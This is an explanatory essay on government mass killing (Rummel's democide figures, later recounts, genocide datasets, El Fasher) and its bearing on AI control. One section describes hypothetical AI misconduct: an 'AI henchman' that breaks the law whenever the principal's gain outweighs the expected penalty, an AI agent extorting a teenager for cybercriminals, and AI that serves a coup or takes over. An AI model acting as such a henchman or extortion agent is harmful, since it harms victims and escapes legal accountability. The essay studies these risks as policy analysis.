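# Mass Killing by Governments and What It Implies for the Control of AI

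## The claim that governments are the most dangerous users of AI

Mass killing by governments means the deliberate killing of large numbers of unarmed people by a state's soldiers, police or officials, by shooting, gas, forced labour or famine. The best-known twentieth-century cases include the Ottoman killing of Armenians during the First World War, the Nazi murder of Europe's Jews, and the deaths under Stalin, Mao Zedong and Pol Pot. In 1944 the Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word genocide for the attempt to destroy a people, and in 1948 the United Nations adopted a convention that made it a crime under international law. Historians and political scientists have since compared the cases, estimated the death tolls and argued over which kinds of government commit mass killing.

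The American political scientist Rudolph Rummel made the broadest of these counts. He estimated that governments killed almost 170 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987, a figure that the magazine First Things quotes from his book *Death by Government*. In *Democide in Totalitarian States* (1993), he summarized his findings as a law: "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely."

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar worry about the state. They argue from history that an AI system that obeyed a government perfectly would be more dangerous than the same system in the hands of malicious individuals. Public discussion of AI misuse, by contrast, often starts with private people, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen or a gang that wants to break into a bank's computers.

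### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Governments have killed far more people than private actors have.
2. That record is a guide to the future.
3. Obedient AI, meaning an AI system that does whatever its controller orders and has no limits of its own, strengthens whoever commands it.
4. Therefore state control of obedient AI is a greater danger than misuse of AI by individuals.

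Writers who hold this view tend to state the conclusion and only one or two of the premises. *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, published in Mises Wire by an American libertarian institute, complains that AI scientists never mention "the 'bad actor' with the worst record of all: the state". The article gives no figures for that record, and the institute distrusted the state long before it wrote about AI. The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar position in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes his advice on new technology in a footnote: "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government". He thought individuals use new tools for many different ends, while governments that get hold of them risk sliding into totalitarianism.

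According to Rummel, whether governments repeat this record depends on how far a society divides power. Where churches, unions, parties, the press and rival parts of the bureaucracy all put pressure on leaders, those leaders rarely agree on anything as extreme as murdering their own citizens, and they fear leaks if they try. Without that pressure, a failed coup, an assassination or a famine can be excuse enough. Vahan P. Roth, in GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands*, adds a legal reason. Politicians can exempt themselves from laws that bind citizens and companies, and can suspend basic liberties when they declare an emergency. Both reasons concern what restrains a government, so they would apply to any powerful tool, not only AI.

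The plainest defence of the premise about strength is an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). Patel argues that AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and that a government starts with a monopoly of violence. His example is surveillance in the United States, which has about 100 million cameras. Suppose software examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the units in which AI companies bill for text and images) and 10 cents per million tokens. Watching every camera for a year would cost about 30 billion dollars, and Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year. The estimate leaves out the work of getting access to the feeds, many of which belong to shops and householders. Still, no agency could have hired enough people to watch them all.

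These premises alone do not show that governments are the most dangerous users of AI, because AI strengthens sects as well as states. If AI multiplies everyone's capacity for harm by the same factor, the ranking does not change. For example, if a government able to kill a million people and a sect able to kill ten both became a hundred times more dangerous, the government would remain far ahead. But AI might instead give anyone who asks the same new ability, such as designing a contagious pathogen. That would help a sect far more than a state that already has weapons laboratories. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, seldom stated, that AI does not favour the weak enough to overturn the historical ranking.

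People on the other side of the dispute doubt this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that individuals and small groups might use AI for bioterrorism, release powerful systems that nobody controls, or spread disinformation. It calls this "bottom-up" misuse. Governments might respond with intense surveillance and try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which opens the way to "top-down" misuse, in which an ever smaller group controls everyone else. The paper treats the two as a trade-off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Patel quotes, is much more strongly opposed to private control. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the American government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He is objecting to a small private company rather than a lone poisoner,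 but the instinct is the same, that a technology this dangerous belongs with the state. Patel replies that private companies may well be the wrong custodians, but that this doesn't make the Pentagon or the White House better ones. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about both kinds of misuse. The Washington Times (2026) reported that his essay of that January warned of both bioterrorism and the rise of autocracy.

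### Words for killing

Whether governments lead the count depends on what goes into it, and the terms in use differ on that point.

The 1948 convention defines genocide as acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The Nazi murder of the Jews is the standard example. The definition leaves out political killings, so scholars added the term politicide for the mass killing of people because of their political or social affiliation. Stalin's execution of purged Communist Party members was politicide. A single campaign can be both genocide and politicide, and Rummel's example is the Soviet deportation and murder of ethnic Germans during the Second World War.

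Democide is Rummel's own, much broader term for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting under government policy, including deaths from deliberate famine and lethal forced labour. He wanted a word for killings that neither genocide nor politicide describes well, such as murder by quota, in which Soviet, Chinese or North Vietnamese authorities told their subordinates how many "enemies" to kill and let them choose the victims. He also interpreted intent broadly. Hundreds of thousands of prisoners died of heat, cold, hunger, thirst or violence on Soviet transports to the labour camps. The regime did not plan these deaths and lost the prisoners' labour, but Rummel counted them as democide because he treated reckless indifference to life as equivalent to intent. A stricter definition would exclude them. Since private killers seldom run camps or prison trains, nearly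 all the deaths in dispute here would be subtracted from the governments' total.

Mass killing means the deliberate killing of large numbers of unarmed people, whoever does it. The Japanese army's massacre at Nanking in 1937, in which Rummel thinks some 200,000 people died, is an example, and a sect that poisoned a city would also be committing mass killing. One-sided violence is a narrower term used by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records deaths in armed conflict. It means deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or an organised armed group, such as the murder of Yazidi villagers by Islamic State fighters in northern Iraq in 2014. The category is useful because it lets researchers put states and armed groups in one table, which they cannot do with democide because only governments commit it by definition.

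### Why perfect obedience can be dangerous

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it follows, such as a ministry, a company or a gang. In an example imagined by O'Keefe and his colleagues, who are legal scholars, the principal is a gang of cybercriminals. The gang plants an AI agent in an online chat group under a false name, with orders to find members who have just made money in cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent picks out a sixteen-year-old. An obedient AI in government service would draw up a list of opposition supporters for arrest because an interior minister asked for one, as readily as it would draw up a train timetable.

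People who warn about obedient machines are often worried about accidental harm. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) concerns systems that carry out a badly chosen goal to the letter, such as trading programs that set off a sudden market crash in pursuit of speed and profit, or a video recommender that spread misinformation because such videos kept people watching. A system that understood what its owner meant would avoid many of those harms, but it would not help the victims of an owner who intended harm.

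That is why success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would not remove the danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it assumes would be powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the system's goals diverge from human ones, it may take over. If they match, the people who control the system hold the same overwhelming power and may use it catastrophically. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that even a perfectly aligned AI would be a catastrophe if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

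O'Keefe and his colleagues describe how such loyalty would work. An AI agent is loyal, in their usage, if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to instructions. Loyal agents can still differ in how they treat the law. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders. What they call an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves the principal, all things considered. A henchman is not reckless, any more than a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Its reasoning comes down to a small sum. Let *B* be the principal's gain from a crime, *p* the chance that the law catches up with the principal, and *C* the cost if it does. The henchman breaks the law when

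*B* > *p* × *C*

and otherwise obeys. (The fully obedient AI of the argument above is simpler still, since it would commit the crime on request even when the sum came out against it.) For an ordinary criminal, *p* and *C* may be large enough to rule out a good deal. For a ruler who appoints the prosecutors, or an agency that the courts cannot touch, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and almost any gain will do.

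Their example from prison law shows that even a small change can have this effect. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. To punish him for insolence, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop it, and the damage is permanent. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden personally, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have no one to sue. The statute allows suits only against a "person", which the AI is not, the state has immunity, and the pharmacy staff acted on a note they believed.

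Human officials may also refuse, delay or leak, and a ruler who staffed a government with obedient AI would no longer face that obstacle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to run their security services. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) foresees a bureaucracy loyal to whoever trains or prompts the models.

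In practice, the state may not be the only party directing an AI system. According to *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), governments seldom build advanced models themselves and mostly work through the companies that do, using laws that approve some models and forbid others. Those companies choose the training data and methods, but an argument that compares only states with individuals leaves them out.

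The conclusion also does not imply a particular remedy. It concerns obedient AI, and O'Keefe and his colleagues would rather change the AI than keep it from governments. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes posts, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a general ban on government use would be wise, because citizens would lose benefits, officials may need trusted AI to oversee private AI, and foreign rivals might not hold back. Someone could therefore accept every premise above and still reject Caplan's advice, or at least the strictest reading of it.

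### What the cases test

Whether governments have killed more people than private actors is a question of counting deaths. The evidence includes Rummel's figures up to 1987 and the Uppsala records since 1989, which cover both governments and armed groups such as the one that attacked El Fasher in Sudan. Some killings are hard to count on either side. In the Congo Free State, which the Belgian king ruled as his own, the armed guards of rubber companies killed for profit, and it is not obvious whether to attribute those deaths to government or to business.

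Governments' record of mass killing might not predict future danger if technology changes who is able to kill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is the test case for this. The record may also predict danger from some governments and not others, which is why it matters what democracies did or supported in Kenya, Tokyo and Indonesia.

Events at Józefów in occupied Poland in 1942, and in Beijing and Leipzig in 1989, help show how much obedient AI would strengthen whoever commands it. In each place some of the people under orders balked, and what their commanders could do about it indicates how much a commander would gain from AI that never balks. American bulk collection after September 2001, which gathered records on a whole population without suspicion of any particular person, and predictive policing in Xinjiang in western China test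 whether machines already in use strengthen their commanders in this way.

The argument that governments are the most dangerous users of AI depends on whether anyone outside the state can limit what its AI will do. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the dispute that followed tests whether a supplier can set such limits. Legislatures have also passed laws on government use of AI, but these laws include exemptions for national security.

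Five questions make the historical cases comparable.

1. Who gave the order? It may have come from a head of state, a local commander or a company director, or it may have been a quota that left the details to others.
2. Who carried it out, and could they refuse? What happened to those who did refuse matters as much as how many there were.
3. What technology contributed? Railways, radio, card indexes and aircraft have all played a part in mass killing, and some massacres needed little beyond rifles or machetes.
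4. How many people died, and on which estimate? Estimates for a single event can differ several times over.
5. What ended it? A foreign army may have stopped the killing, or the killers' own side may have. Sometimes there was nobody left to kill.

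## Rummel's count of people killed by governments, 1900–1987

The claim that governments have killed far more people than private actors usually rests on Rummel's total of almost 170 million. He derived this total for *Death by Government* by combining over 8,100 published estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes or groups. He describes a four-step procedure in the book's opening chapter, in *20th Century Democide*, and in his later statistical tables.

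1. Sort the estimates for each regime by kind of killing, such as executions, deaths in camps or massacres of a particular minority.
2. Settle on a low, a middle and a high figure for each kind.
3. Where two kinds may include the same victims, assume a percentage of overlap and reduce the sum accordingly.
4. Add the kinds together to get a low, a middle and a high toll for the regime, then add up the middle tolls of all 219.

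Rummel's middle estimates of the number of people killed by governments from 1900 to 1987 add up to 169,198,000. He thought the true figures were highly unlikely to fall outside his ranges, but the ranges were wide, and he said the total could conceivably be close to 360 million.

The distribution of deaths is heavy-tailed, with a few regimes accounting for most of the total. Fifteen regimes that each killed a million people or more account for 151 million of the 169 million deaths. According to *R. J. Rummel on Genocide*, a summary of his results, four of them killed far more than the rest: the Soviet Union with 62 million, Communist China with 35 million, Nazi Germany with 21 million and Nationalist China with about 10 million. A serious error in the estimate for one of those four would affect the total more than errors in the estimates for a hundred small dictatorships.

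Rummel's broad definition of government also included de facto governments, meaning rebels or warlords who ruled territory without recognition. His total therefore includes killings by the Chinese warlords of 1917 to 1949, Mao's guerrillas before they took power and, in wartime Yugoslavia, the communist Partisans and their royalist rivals, the Chetniks. Mao's guerrillas alone account for more than 3 million deaths. Another researcher might call all of these groups non-state actors. Because democide excludes private killers, his figures alone cannot show how much worse governments are than they are.

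Rummel later raised his total to 262 million, according to the political scientist Barbara Harff's 2017 assessment of his work. He had increased his estimate for colonial rule and had come to believe that the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, was an intended result of government policy. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) describes a 2005 essay in which he raised China's toll by 38 million, to 73 million, mainly because of this change in his view of Mao's intent.

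### The dispute over Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia is a good case for checking Rummel's method because he published his calculations for it. His *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide* estimates that Josip Broz Tito's communist regime killed between 585,000 and 2,130,000 people. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) settled on 1,072,000.

Rummel began with estimates of the "anti-communists", opponents and "collaborators" whom the regime killed from 1945 on, and added the people the Partisans killed after taking Belgrade in October 1944. He then added estimates of murdered Croats. The earlier figures probably included many of them, so he subtracted an assumed overlap of 75 per cent from the low estimate, 50 per cent from the middle and 25 per cent from the high. For example, if the sources gave 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 Croat victims, he would add 25,000, 100,000 and 225,000. A threefold range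 in the sources would become a ninefold range in what he added.

Rummel had only two estimates of deaths in the prison camps, so he multiplied the number of prisoners by assumed annual death rates of 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent up to 1955, and half those rates for the next ten years. That gave 17,000 to 206,000 deaths, which he again reduced for overlap. He added the deaths of German and Italian prisoners, Muslims, Albanians and at least 10,000 captured Chetniks. He supplied the Chetnik figure himself because he could find no overall total.

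Rummel then tested his estimate. Three published estimates of the regime's killing were below his minimum, but he set them aside because two covered only part of the killing and the third gave no basis. His middle and high figures for battle deaths and wartime democide were also well above Yugoslavia's total war dead, which he put at 1.6 to 2 million. He responded that the war toll, which was close to an official 1.7 million, might have missed some kinds of killing. A second check satisfied him. Yugoslavia's population in 1965 was below its expected size by enough to account for all the deaths he had estimated, although that shortfall also included children who were never born.

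This defence looks weak beside the demographic research. Two Yugoslav researchers, Bogoljub Kočović in 1985 and Vladimir Žerjavić in 1989, had recalculated Yugoslavia's war losses at just over 1 million, including soldiers. Rummel's minimum for wartime democide alone, by all parties to the conflict, is 1,230,000.

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Tomislav Dulić (2004) found that Rummel's estimates for Tito's Yugoslavia came largely from hearsay and from unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. The middle figures were much too high compared with demographic research in the former Yugoslavia, and they contradicted Rummel's own data on the population gap. Dulić also rejected the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. That assumption is doubtful wherever the guesses lie far apart, because an estimate cannot fall below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. For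 example, if one writer reports 50,000 dead and another a million, the midpoint is 525,000, nearly all of which comes from the higher figure.

Rummel's count of 1,072,000 people killed under Tito illustrates how large his errors may be. Researchers at Tufts University estimate that 120,000 to 140,000 people died between 1945 and 1948 as Tito's forces crushed their defeated opponents and drove out ethnic Germans and Hungarians. That is about an eighth of Rummel's figure. Rummel also counted the last year of the war and two decades of prison deaths, but those would have to add more than 900,000 deaths to explain the difference.

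Rummel objected to the critique, and Dulić answered him in the same issue of the *Journal of Peace Research*. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) complained that Rummel had offered no estimates of his own to set against Dulić's and had avoided the central point, the quality of the sources. Dulić argued that the flaw might well affect other countries, because it lay in a method Rummel used everywhere, but he left open whether a full revision would change the results significantly.

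Harff had argued more broadly in a 1996 review that Rummel's numbers were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". Twenty years later she was more forgiving. She wrote that killers seldom count their victims accurately, that colonial officials kept few records of births and deaths, and that anyone who compares 190 countries has to rely on specialists selectively. She thought a search for patterns did not need absolute precision.

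Harff had learned some of this from her own work on Cambodia. She first estimated that 1.9 to 3 million people died under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979, in a population of about 7 million. She lowered her estimate after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Rummel thought the regime had killed over 31 per cent of Cambodians, or about 2.2 million on Harff's population figure. Harff defends starting with a high estimate in such cases, because the perpetrators are unlikely to say how many they killed and the population data are poor. This is a reasonable way to avoid missing a genocide, but in a sum of 219 entries it makes nearly every error an overestimate.

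### A recount of three governments

Rummel's three largest entries, the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany, total 118 million deaths. More recent estimates for the same three governments show how much the total depends on how deaths from famine and forced labour are counted.

Soviet archives that became available after 1991 contain records of 799,455 executions between 1921 and 1953. Recorded deaths in the labour camps and during deportations bring the total to about 3.3 million. Historians put the famine of the early 1930s at 5.5 to 8.7 million deaths, and the table uses the middle of that range.

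*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) lists 10 million people killed directly by the Chinese government in campaigns beginning in 1950. Estimates of deaths in China's 1959–61 famine range from about 15 million to 55 million, and 30 million is a common middle figure.

Harff counts about 5.5 million Holocaust victims, including Jews and Roma. About 3 million Soviet prisoners of war also died in German captivity, mostly from hunger, disease and exposure.

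| Millions of deaths | Rummel's original figure | Direct killing only | With forced labour and deportation | With famine and starvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 62 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Communist China | 35 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Nazi Germany | 21 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Together | 118 | 16.3 | 18.8 | 58.9 |

The figures are rough, and some are certainly too low. The Chinese row has no entry for labour camps because historians don't agree on a number. The German row leaves out millions of Polish and Soviet civilians, and its first figure already includes Jews who died of hunger or forced labour. The table still shows where the large disagreements are.

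Rummel's most surprising figure is for forced labour. He believed that the Soviet camps had killed almost 40 million people over some seventy years, nearly a quarter of his world total. Camp records show 2 or 3 million deaths. The records miss some deaths, since commandants released dying prisoners, and they cover a shorter period than Rummel did, but no plausible correction would raise the number to 40 million. Rummel published his book on Soviet killing in 1990, before historians could use the records, and he never recalculated his total from them.

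Counting famine deaths raises the total by about 40 million, and 30 million of those come from one Chinese famine that Rummel's original total left out. Whether those 30 million belong in the count depends on what Mao's government knew and wanted as the grain ran out. Rummel judged intent by outcomes, as Harff puts it, and eventually included them. A prosecutor in a genocide trial would need much more evidence of intent.

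The other 216 regimes and groups on Rummel's list account for about 51 million deaths. Adding these deaths to the recount gives a world total of about 67 million for direct killing, 70 million with forced labour and 110 million with famine. Removing Mao's guerrillas, the warlords and the Yugoslav irregulars takes away about 4 million more and moves those deaths to the non-state side of any comparison. The 51 million figure comes from the method that Dulić criticized, so it is probably too high as well.

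Even on the narrowest definition, governments still killed tens of millions of people in the recount. Butcher and colleagues cite a separate estimate, by Charles Anderton, of more than 84 million civilians killed in genocides and mass killings since 1900, compared with fewer than 250,000 people killed by terrorists. The comparison is much harder with ordinary murder and with the armed groups that Rummel counted on the government side.

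### Narrower datasets

Researchers who want to explain genocide rarely use Rummel's figures, because his category is too broad. Harff and her colleagues built a narrower list, which covers only genocides and politicides and contains 44 cases from 1955 to 2017. A case qualifies if governing elites or their agents, or either side in a civil war, pursue a group's destruction as a sustained policy. The list includes rebels only if they are contending for power in a civil war. Coders look for violence that lasts longer than six months and kills a substantial portion of the group.

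Butcher and colleagues wanted a dataset that would also include genocides that somebody stopped, such as Indonesia's violence in East Timor in 1999, which ended after outside intervention and is not on Harff's list. They define targeted mass killing as the direct killing of unarmed members of a group by a formally organised armed force, with at least 25 deaths in a year. The force must intend to destroy the group or to make its members fear for its survival. The dataset has 201 such episodes from 1946 to 2017, of which 85 also have at least 1,000 deaths and evidence of stated intent or organised preparation. Between 1955 and 2017 there are 72 of these, compared with Harff's 44. A 2024 version extends the records to 2022, according to the Australian National University's *About the Targeted Mass Killing dataset*.

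In the list up to 2017, a government, or an army or police unit, is the perpetrator in only 106 of the 201 episodes, but those episodes account for about 15.5 million of the 20.2 million deaths, or 77 per cent. The largest of the other episodes is the Chinese Communist Party's campaign beginning in 1947, with 3.5 million deaths. The party did not take power until 1949, but counting it as a government before then, as Rummel does, raises the state share of deaths to 94 per cent.

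The data behind these percentages have several problems. Several rows repeat the same toll for two perpetrators. For example, the 120,000 dead in Burundi in 1993 appear under both the army and a rival party. Some Cold War sources include deaths from hunger and disease, which the definition excludes. Butcher and colleagues also think they have probably missed non-state killings from the Cold War, when records were poorer. They count only killers with a military presence in the country, which excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001 and most of the private mass killing that worries people who write about bioterrorism.

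### Which governments kill

Rummel argued that governments kill more when they have more power. He added up his low and high figures for democratic, authoritarian and totalitarian regimes, and the three ranges did not overlap. Democracies had the lowest totals and totalitarian regimes the highest. This is his best answer to complaints about his middle figures, since the ranking does not depend on them. But his low figures may also be too high, which weakens the answer. For Yugoslavia, even his low figure was several times the Tufts estimate for the worst years.

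Harff accepts that unchecked power makes mass killing easier but calls it "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, but its executions number only in the hundreds. She also cites Uzbekistan, though Butcher and colleagues record about 1,000 deaths there in 2005. Sri Lanka, a democracy, killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989–90, when it sent military squads to hunt down members and suspected supporters of a rebel party.

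Harff's 2003 study asked why some crises end in genocide and others do not. She took 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to a genocide or politicide, and looked at conditions in each country a year before the killing started. The risk was higher where

- the upheaval was severe,
- the country had a previous genocide or politicide,
- the rulers held an exclusionary ideology, one that marks some people as having no place in the society,
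- the rulers came mainly from an ethnic minority,
- the government was autocratic, or
- the country had little foreign trade.

Together these six factors distinguished the crises that led to genocide from the others with 74 per cent accuracy. That is useful for a watch list but misclassifies about a quarter of the cases. Autocracy is only one of the six, and all of them apply to crises that have already begun.

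Other researchers have looked more closely at what rulers want. Matthew Krain found that genocides and politicides often follow abrupt changes of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that mass killing in civil wars is most likely where a regime faces a major armed challenge, which fits Sri Lanka. In his book *Final Solutions* (2004), Valentino argued that the type of regime does not matter and explained mass killing by the leaders' motives. In his view, some leaders kill to take something from people, as in ethnic cleansing, colonial expansion or the forced collectivisation of farms, and others kill to make people submit, as in campaigns against guerrillas or wars of conquest.

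The evidence only partly supports Rummel. Butcher and colleagues ran regressions on data from 1946 to 2016. The odds that a government would begin a targeted mass killing were roughly four times as high with a successful coup and about three times as high with a war between states. Each doubling of a country's income per head was associated with odds about a third lower. The researchers conclude that regime type has no significant association with killing by governments. Yet in their results, electoral democracies had only about a quarter of the odds of closed autocracies (those without real multiparty elections), a statistically significant difference. Electoral democracies also had a much higher rate of mass killing by non-state groups. Butcher and colleagues make no causal claims from these associations.

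Rummel's theory allows for this more than his slogan does. He thought the killing required unchecked power, an excuse to begin, and an elite that felt threatened by some group or saw it as less than human. Most autocracies lack that combination in most years. Many can also stay in power with less violence, because if the secret police arrest ten organisers, the government may not need to shoot ten thousand demonstrators.

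Butcher and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why richer countries commit fewer mass killings. A wealthy state may have enough intelligence and security capacity to deal with armed challengers without mass murder. If they are right, a dictatorship with better surveillance might kill fewer people while tightening its control over the rest, and death counts would not reflect the tighter control.

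## El Fasher and the killing done outside governments since 1989

Rummel's count stops in 1987 and leaves out killings by private groups or individuals. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records begin in 1989 and include killings by armed groups. They show a sharp rise in the killing of civilians in 2025, mainly because a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

### The fall of El Fasher

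El Fasher is the capital of North Darfur, in western Sudan, and in 2025 it was the last city in Darfur where Sudan's army had a garrison. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with the army since April 2023, besieged it for 18 months and cut off food, water, medicine and aid. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Find 'Hallmarks of Genocide' in Sudan's War-Torn Darfur* quotes a survivor who ate livestock feed and, when that ran out, animal skin soaked in water.

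The RSF took El Fasher on 26 October 2025. Its fighters executed people door to door, shot indiscriminately and bombed from drones, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026). In one incident described by UN News (2026), they fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 people sheltering at a university dormitory and killed about 500. They singled out the Zaghawa and the Fur, two of Darfur's largest non-Arab peoples. Survivors heard fighters ask whether anyone was Zaghawa and threaten to kill all the Zaghawa they found.

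Mishra (2026) reports in *Sudan* that a UN fact-finding mission found "hallmarks of genocide" in the operation, though its finding does not bind any court. The mission's chairman said the killing was planned and organised and that senior RSF leaders had publicly endorsed it, which suggests that the orders came from high up. The RSF's commander, General Mohammed Hamdan Dagalo, has acknowledged abuses by his fighters but disputed their scale, according to The Independent's *UN experts say destruction by Sudan's rebels in el-Fasher*.

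The fighters do not seem to have been reluctant. Akinwotu (2026) reported that they filmed the violence and shared the footage widely, including scenes in which they trample over people they have just shot. The footage does not show how many others held back. Apart from the drones, most of the killing required no advanced technology. The siege had already weakened the population, and fighters with guns could choose whom to kill by asking people their ethnic group.

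The UN repeatedly warned of atrocities before El Fasher fell, but no outside force stopped the killing. In Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026), a resident who went back compares the damage to a tsunami. A year after the attack, the city was largely abandoned, and Dafallah writes in *A Genocide Was Committed in Sudan's El Fasher* (2026) that nobody had been held accountable.

### How many people died

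The UN Human Rights Office recorded over 6,000 killings in the first three days alone. According to allAfrica, the office interviewed more than 140 victims and witnesses and recorded at least 4,400 killings in the city and over 1,600 on the roads along which people fled. It called the true toll "undoubtedly significantly higher".

Higher death tolls depend on how many of the missing are assumed dead. UN officials said that only 40 per cent of the city's 260,000 residents got out alive, which leaves about 156,000 unaccounted for. Some are dead, but others may be in detention or in places that aid workers cannot reach. CIVICUS Lens' *Sudan in crisis* gives 60,000 as the lowest estimate of the dead. Akinwotu attributes a figure of more than 60,000 to the UN, though this is ten times what the UN's human rights office documented.

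Uppsala's worldwide count of deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025. Its analysts name El Fasher as the major reason, though its annual summary has no separate figure for the city. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which works from Uppsala's data, says the massacre killed tens of thousands of civilians. ACLED, a monitoring organisation that codes individual violent events, has a much lower figure. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) attributes just over 4,200 civilian deaths to RSF attacks in all of Sudan in the first eleven months of 2025, which ACLED warns is likely to be a significant undercount.

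### Whether the RSF is a non-state actor

Sudan's government created the RSF. When rebels rose up in Darfur in 2003, the dictator Omar al-Bashir used Arab militias known as the Janjaweed against them and the communities they came from. In 2013 his government organised Janjaweed fighters into the RSF, and a 2017 law gave it legal standing. After Bashir fell in 2019, Dagalo became deputy head of the council that ruled Sudan. He and the head of the army fell out, and by April 2023 their forces were fighting each other.

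Uppsala nevertheless treats the RSF as a non-state group. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines the government as the party that controls the capital, and the army had retaken Khartoum in the spring of 2025, so it counted as the government in October. If the RSF had won in Khartoum, Uppsala might have listed the same fighters as government forces.

The RSF also did much of what governments do. It controlled almost all of western Sudan. In February 2025 it joined other armed groups in the Sudan Founding Alliance, and it captured El Fasher as part of that alliance, according to UCDP's *Government of Sudan*. ACLED's *Fighting moves to Kordofan as Sudan's east–west divide solidifies* (2025) describes the army and the RSF as building parallel governments, though no state has recognised the RSF's. Rummel counted warlords with territory as de facto governments, so he would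 probably have counted the RSF as one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) calls on other countries to speak out against the United Arab Emirates' military support for the RSF, which the UAE denies providing.

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda shows that killings by the same group can be classified differently depending on when they happened. A militia called the Interahamwe did most of the killing. It was "government-sponsored and government-controlled", according to UCDP's *Interahamwe, ex-FAR*, so the deaths count as killings by the state. In July 1994 the rebels won, their leaders became the government, and the Interahamwe fled to what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where it went on killing civilians as a non-state armed group.

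Other groups that Uppsala classes as non-state also had a lot in common with states. *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors* (Eck and Hultman, 2016) lists the five worst cases of a group killing civilians in a single year between 1989 and 2014. The ADFL, a Congolese rebel alliance, accounts for two of them, with 30,110 deaths in 1996 and 5,016 in 1997. It fought alongside Rwanda's army and took power in Congo in 1997. The Bosnian Serb forces, who killed 8,360 civilians in 1995, had their own parliament and army and Serbia's backing. These three cases make up about a quarter of all one-sided killing by non-state groups in the period. Islamic State and Boko Haram account for the other two, with about 4,000 deaths each in 2014. Islamic State was governing several cities at the time.

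Killing on this scale outside governments has therefore come mostly from organisations with territory, a chain of command and often a friendly government. People who worry about individuals misusing AI usually have someone much weaker in mind.

### What the Uppsala figures leave out

Uppsala University's *UCDP* puts deaths from all organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600. One-sided violence caused 76,500 of these deaths, and fighting between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, caused 14,500. Nearly all the rest, about 153,000, were battle deaths in conflicts that involved at least one government. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) attributes almost 5,900 of the one-sided killings to governments and singles out the violence after Tanzania's election. Non-state groups therefore committed 92 per cent of the one-sided killings.

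Governments look better in these figures than they would under a broader definition. Uppsala counts civilians who die in crossfire, or under bombardment of a military target, as battle deaths, not as victims of one-sided violence. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) gives Uppsala's 2025 toll for the war between Israel and Hamas as 14,400, which is included in the battle total. *The uncounted dead*, a critique of the Uppsala data, argues that the coding rules give too much weight to governments' accounts, especially when civilians die in airstrikes and shelling. States own most of the aircraft and heavy artillery, so any bias in classifying those deaths favours them.

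Pettersson's codebook also excludes people whom a government kills in its own prisons or other facilities. If Sudan's army shot a hundred detainees in a military jail, they would not count as victims of one-sided violence, though they would if the RSF shot them in a jail of its own. Applied literally to the 1940s, the rule would exclude the people killed in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The dataset does not count deaths from hunger and disease either. Repressive states may also hide more of their killing because they censor journalists, and Eck and Hultman warn that this biases every dataset that draws on press reports.

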